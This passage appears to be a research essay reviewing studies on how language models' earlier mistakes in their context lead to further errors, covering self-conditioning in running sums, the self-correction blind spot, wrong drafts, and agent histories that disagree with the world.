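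The underlying rates suggest that bigger models are more reliable, although Chakrabarti concludes the opposite. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell with model size from 74% to 29%, so the chance after an unsupported one must have fallen from about 80% to about 50%. Errors also became more frequent towards the end of an answer. On one benchmark, the estimated error rate rose from 11% at the start to 28% at the end for the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 63% to 72% for the smallest model. The larger model's rate rose more in relative terms but stayed far lower throughout.

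Unsupported claims could also cluster because a model knows little about part of a topic. To test whether one unsupported claim leads to another, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to find tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, and made those tokens less likely. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the repeat errors. Some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

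Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which bears more directly on delusions. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. Unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first in a run. A delusion could explain this, because a model that treats its first guess as established should be more certain about what follows. But earlier sentences also limit what can sensibly come next, which would lower the entropy even without a delusion.

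### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the first experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

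Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a mistake isn't counted again on later turns. The decline could have come from the length of the context or from the errors in it.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must be due to length. Length can't explain differences in accuracy between histories with different shares of errors, because the edited histories are equally long.

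Accuracy fell with length and with earlier errors. Length affected larger models less, and three very large models without a thinking phase (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and found that scale did not reduce it.

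Self-conditioning does not decrease as models get larger, which is a reason to doubt that it is only exposure bias. If it came from a lack of skill in unfamiliar contexts, better predictors should show less of it. But even a perfect predictor of human text would predict more mistakes from a writer who has already made some.

Suppose that 90% of writers are careful and make a mistake on 1% of turns, while the other 10% are careless and make one on 30%. The writer's reliability is hidden, so a good predictor initially assigns a mistake a probability of 3.9%. After one mistake, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and the expected error rate rises to 23%. A model that generates text from this prediction will then make more mistakes. Under the intervening formula, the model's own mistake would not be evidence about the type of writer, and the rate would stay at 3.9%.

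Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation by comparing self-conditioning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Their experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because long histories full of wrong totals are also unlike most training text, and even large models may handle them badly for that reason.

#### Why thinking helped

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that earlier turns may affect the models less because the software deletes their old reasoning, so they reason about each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier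 answers, which fits the second explanation.

A further test with Gemma3 12B, a non-thinking model, kept only the most recent turns in the context. The model did better with fewer turns, so removing old turns can help without retraining. This method suits the running-sum task because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. The improvement may come from removing earlier errors or from shortening the context, since deleting turns does both.

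Non-thinking models still got worse as the share of errors rose, even when prompted to reason step by step. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 models at first but used up their context sooner. The same instruction made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models.

Even if reinforcement learning explains the thinking models' resistance to self-conditioning, human feedback may not have contributed, because training for reasoning can use problems whose answers a program checks. The large models that self-conditioned were also released chat models, so any feedback training they had received did not prevent self-conditioning.

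Thinking models can also stay accurate over long stretches of written working. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a whole sum in one turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success. Under the constant-error formula, that is about one unrepaired mistake per 10,000 additions. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers without written working, while its thinking version, R1, could add over 100.

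Self-conditioning may also affect practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they caution that deciding which steps were correct was subjective.

### Whose mistake is it?

In the running-sum test, every mistake appeared under the model's own name. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, instead placed the same mistake either in the model's answer or in the user's message, and recorded how often the model still reached the right final answer. The "blind spot" is

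1 − accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake

If a model recovers from 60% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of the same mistakes in its own turn, the blind spot is 67%. The average over 14 open models without a thinking phase was 64.5%.

Confounding could produce this difference, since SFT can teach a model that text in its own turn is well informed. But exposure bias could produce it too, because a model trained only on polished answers has not been trained to correct itself partway through one. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the answers of several ordinary SFT datasets, and the median was zero. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

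Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. The table gives average accuracy after a mistake in the model's own turn:

| Model | Without thinking | Without thinking, "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

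The models evidently could find the right answer, but we can't tell from this why they didn't. "Wait" might prompt a skill they rarely practise, or the models might take it as evidence that the writer has noticed a mistake.

The two Qwen3 rows are especially useful because each compares the same model with thinking on and off. According to Tsui, the Qwen3 models went through reinforcement learning and then further fine-tuning that combined the two modes, yet the blind spot remained when thinking was off. Reinforcement learning at some point in training is therefore not enough to remove the blind spot.

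Fine-tuning can also shrink the blind spot without reinforcement learning. Two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 600,000 of R1's reasoning records had a blind spot 84% smaller on average than the corresponding instruction-tuned Llama models. Tsui got a 76% reduction in one 8-billion-parameter model from 5,306 such records. Both cases used teacher forcing on another model's text, and the blind spot shrank because that text contained corrections.

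All of these figures come from mistakes that Tsui inserted. When models saw their own natural mistakes presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rates in the snowballing study were 67% and 87%, but its questions were chosen so that false claims would be easy to check. Models may fail to correct ordinary mistakes mainly because they can't recognise them, whoever wrote them.

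Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a related test on nine models. They left a false claim in the model's reasoning, added a second copy labelled as a user message, tool result or stored memory, and asked the model to audit the work. Where the effect was significant, the second copy raised the share of answers that explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and label. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false claim without the second copy, but rejected it 87% of the time when the copy was labelled as a memory.

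The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the control condition had no second copy. In one model, part of the effect remained when only brackets or another neutral marker set off the copy. Each setting had only 30 problems. More importantly for confounding, models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore measured whether models point out an error, and a model may not believe an error it leaves unmentioned.

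### Wrong drafts in the prompt

Thinking protected Qwen3 in the running-sum task, but it offers much less protection when the model has to study a wrong solution. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two incorrect drafts along with a problem and told them to check each draft before solving it. These are some of the scores on hard problems from the 2024 AIME:

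| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, while the open models often lost much of theirs. The set contained only ten problems, but the open models also generally did worse with wrong drafts on seven other tests.

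Thinking may help mainly by letting a model ignore old answers, which would explain why this result differs from the running-sum result. In the running sum, the user's next word starts a new, simple calculation, whereas here the instructions direct the model's attention to the mistake. This result seems inconsistent with the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model unaffected by errors in its context.

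The drafts came from a few selected models and appeared in the prompt, so the test doesn't show how models respond to text they treat as their own. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its previous attempt. A majority vote over independent attempts improved accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues also labelled the drafts as wrong and warned the models not to copy them. On most tests, accuracy was still well below its level without a draft. In a number puzzle where solutions can be compared by structure, the new solutions still resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written from scratch did. A model told that a draft is wrong has no reason to treat the draft's answer as evidence, so a tendency to reuse patterns in the context explains this part of the effect better than a false belief about the answer does.

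### Injecting text into a long task

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed up the running-sum study. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed up to 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers and recognise any code it had seen before. The model's own answers, including mistakes, stayed in its history.

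The counter is the simplest part, and without added text the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps on either of two computers. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on each computer. The block had no clear effect on the sums.

In another experiment, Serval changed one number in the model's history to 10 more than the true count. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

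Serval's test shows a wrong value passing from step to step, whereas the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues shows self-conditioning, in which new mistakes become more likely. A conversation can have either problem without the other. A counter that goes from 110 to 111 when it should go from 100 to 101 started from a wrong value but performed the update correctly, so the step would count as correct in the running-sum study.

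Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs when the context included the irrelevant block. It failed in none when a reminder was added at every step, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length was added instead. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, with no visible effect in 5 of the 15 runs with an error.

The repeated reminder acts like an observation in the theory of confounding, because it gives the model information from outside its own output. But Serval points out that the instructions told the model to carry its count forward. When the model continues from a wrong count, it may therefore just be following the rule "add one to the last number", with no belief about how reliable that number is. The experiment also doesn't show that all late errors come from earlier ones. Even in runs with no earlier mistakes, the model failed to recognise repeated codes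 more often late in the task, although this comparison rests on very few errors.

### When the history and the world disagree

Correcting a model's history helps in the running-sum task because nothing outside the conversation depends on the old answers. If an agent has made a mistaken booking or database change, correcting its history doesn't undo the mistake.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents in 319 planning tasks after each had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point with different versions of the history. With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. Accuracy fell to 44% when an edited history showed the agent entering the correct value but the plan still contained the wrong one. Accuracy was 66% with a note that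 pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51% with a note that had no useful content.

The models did worse with the correct value in the history than without it, possibly because the edited history made the entry look finished. But most of the loss fell on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The edit also changed both the agent's action and the system's confirmation of it. The confirmation is an observation that models are normally right to trust, so the result doesn't show that they mistook an action for evidence.

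A second experiment varied the confirmation and the world separately. An agent had just made a change to a database. Pakhomov and colleagues either kept the change or undid it, and independently told the next model that it had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of whole tasks that the two models then completed:

| | Told that the change succeeded | Told that the change failed |
|---|---|---|
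| Change was present | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| Change was absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |

A true message helped in both cases. A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, presumably because it often led the model not to repeat the missing step. The two messages also differed in wording, which may explain part of the difference in their effects.

Training or software that removes signs of past mistakes can reduce exposure bias by bringing the context closer to the polished text the model trained on. But if the mistakes still have effects outside the conversation, removing those signs also hides evidence the model needs, and the clean history can mislead it. Most of these runs started from another model's history, so they don't measure how a model treats its own.

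### Later turns in a conversation

Serval cites a 2025 paper by Laban and colleagues for the finding that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem in multi-turn data analysis. Forgetting earlier information, working from the wrong version of the data, and building correctly on a wrong earlier result together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. Building on a wrong result was the most common of the three, so the models more often carried forward errors from material they still had than forgot earlier material.

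RLHF can leave exposure bias largely in place even though the model writes every answer that is scored. Usually, the training prompt is a stored conversation, and the model writes only the next reply. The earlier assistant turns may come from a person, another model or an old checkpoint, so training is on-policy only within a reply. In use, the model's third reply follows two of its own replies and the user's reactions to them.

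In an invented example, a model makes a mistake in 5% of its replies when the conversation so far is clean (free of mistakes), and in 15% once it contains a mistake. A developer who tests only replies to clean, stored conversations measures an error rate of 5%. In real conversations, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the first nine replies is wrong, so the tenth reply is wrong 8.7% of the time. Further training on clean conversations could lower the 5% rate without changing the 15% rate.

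REFUEL, a method that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this mismatch by training on whole conversations between the current model and a simulated user. The earlier turns then contain the model's own mistakes and the replies to them, which should reduce exposure bias between turns. Including the model's own earlier turns in the context also meets one of the conditions for removing the confounding. But if the simulated user can't tell a false claim from a true one, the conversation contains no evidence against the false claim, and a confident guess can keep receiving a high score. Training an agent on whole tasks has an advantage here, because a database result or a failed program can show that the model is wrong even when no person does.

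### Telling the two problems apart

Most of these tests use sums, puzzles or other questions that the model could in principle answer from its context. When an error spreads in such a task, the cause could be an unfamiliar context or the model relying too heavily on earlier words. The snowballing test and the blind spot are ambiguous in the same way.

The running-sum result comes closest to separating exposure bias from confounding, because self-conditioning did not shrink with scale. The experiment would be much more informative if researchers also presented the same wrong totals as another person's work, in equally long histories, and asked the model to continue. If these totals hurt performance just as much, the unfamiliar content would be the likelier cause. If the totals hurt performance only when attributed to the model itself, the model must be drawing some conclusion from who wrote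 them. That conclusion might be about its own reliability, so the test would not show that the model has a false belief about the world.

Testing for that belief requires a fact the model can't know, such as a restaurant's menu. Researchers could record the probability the model gives to cheeseburgers before and after having it guess a dish at random. The guess should not change that probability. As a control, a sentence from someone who has read the menu should raise it. Both sentences would be short and ordinary, so exposure bias should have little effect.

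Measuring what RLHF contributes would require running the same test on one model after pretraining, after SFT and after RLHF, which the comparisons described here don't do. The "base" models in Tsui's tables are mostly instruction-tuned chat models, and their reasoning counterparts differ in both training data and training method. Chat models with open weights and published intermediate checkpoints, such as Tülu 3, would allow this three-stage test without any new training.
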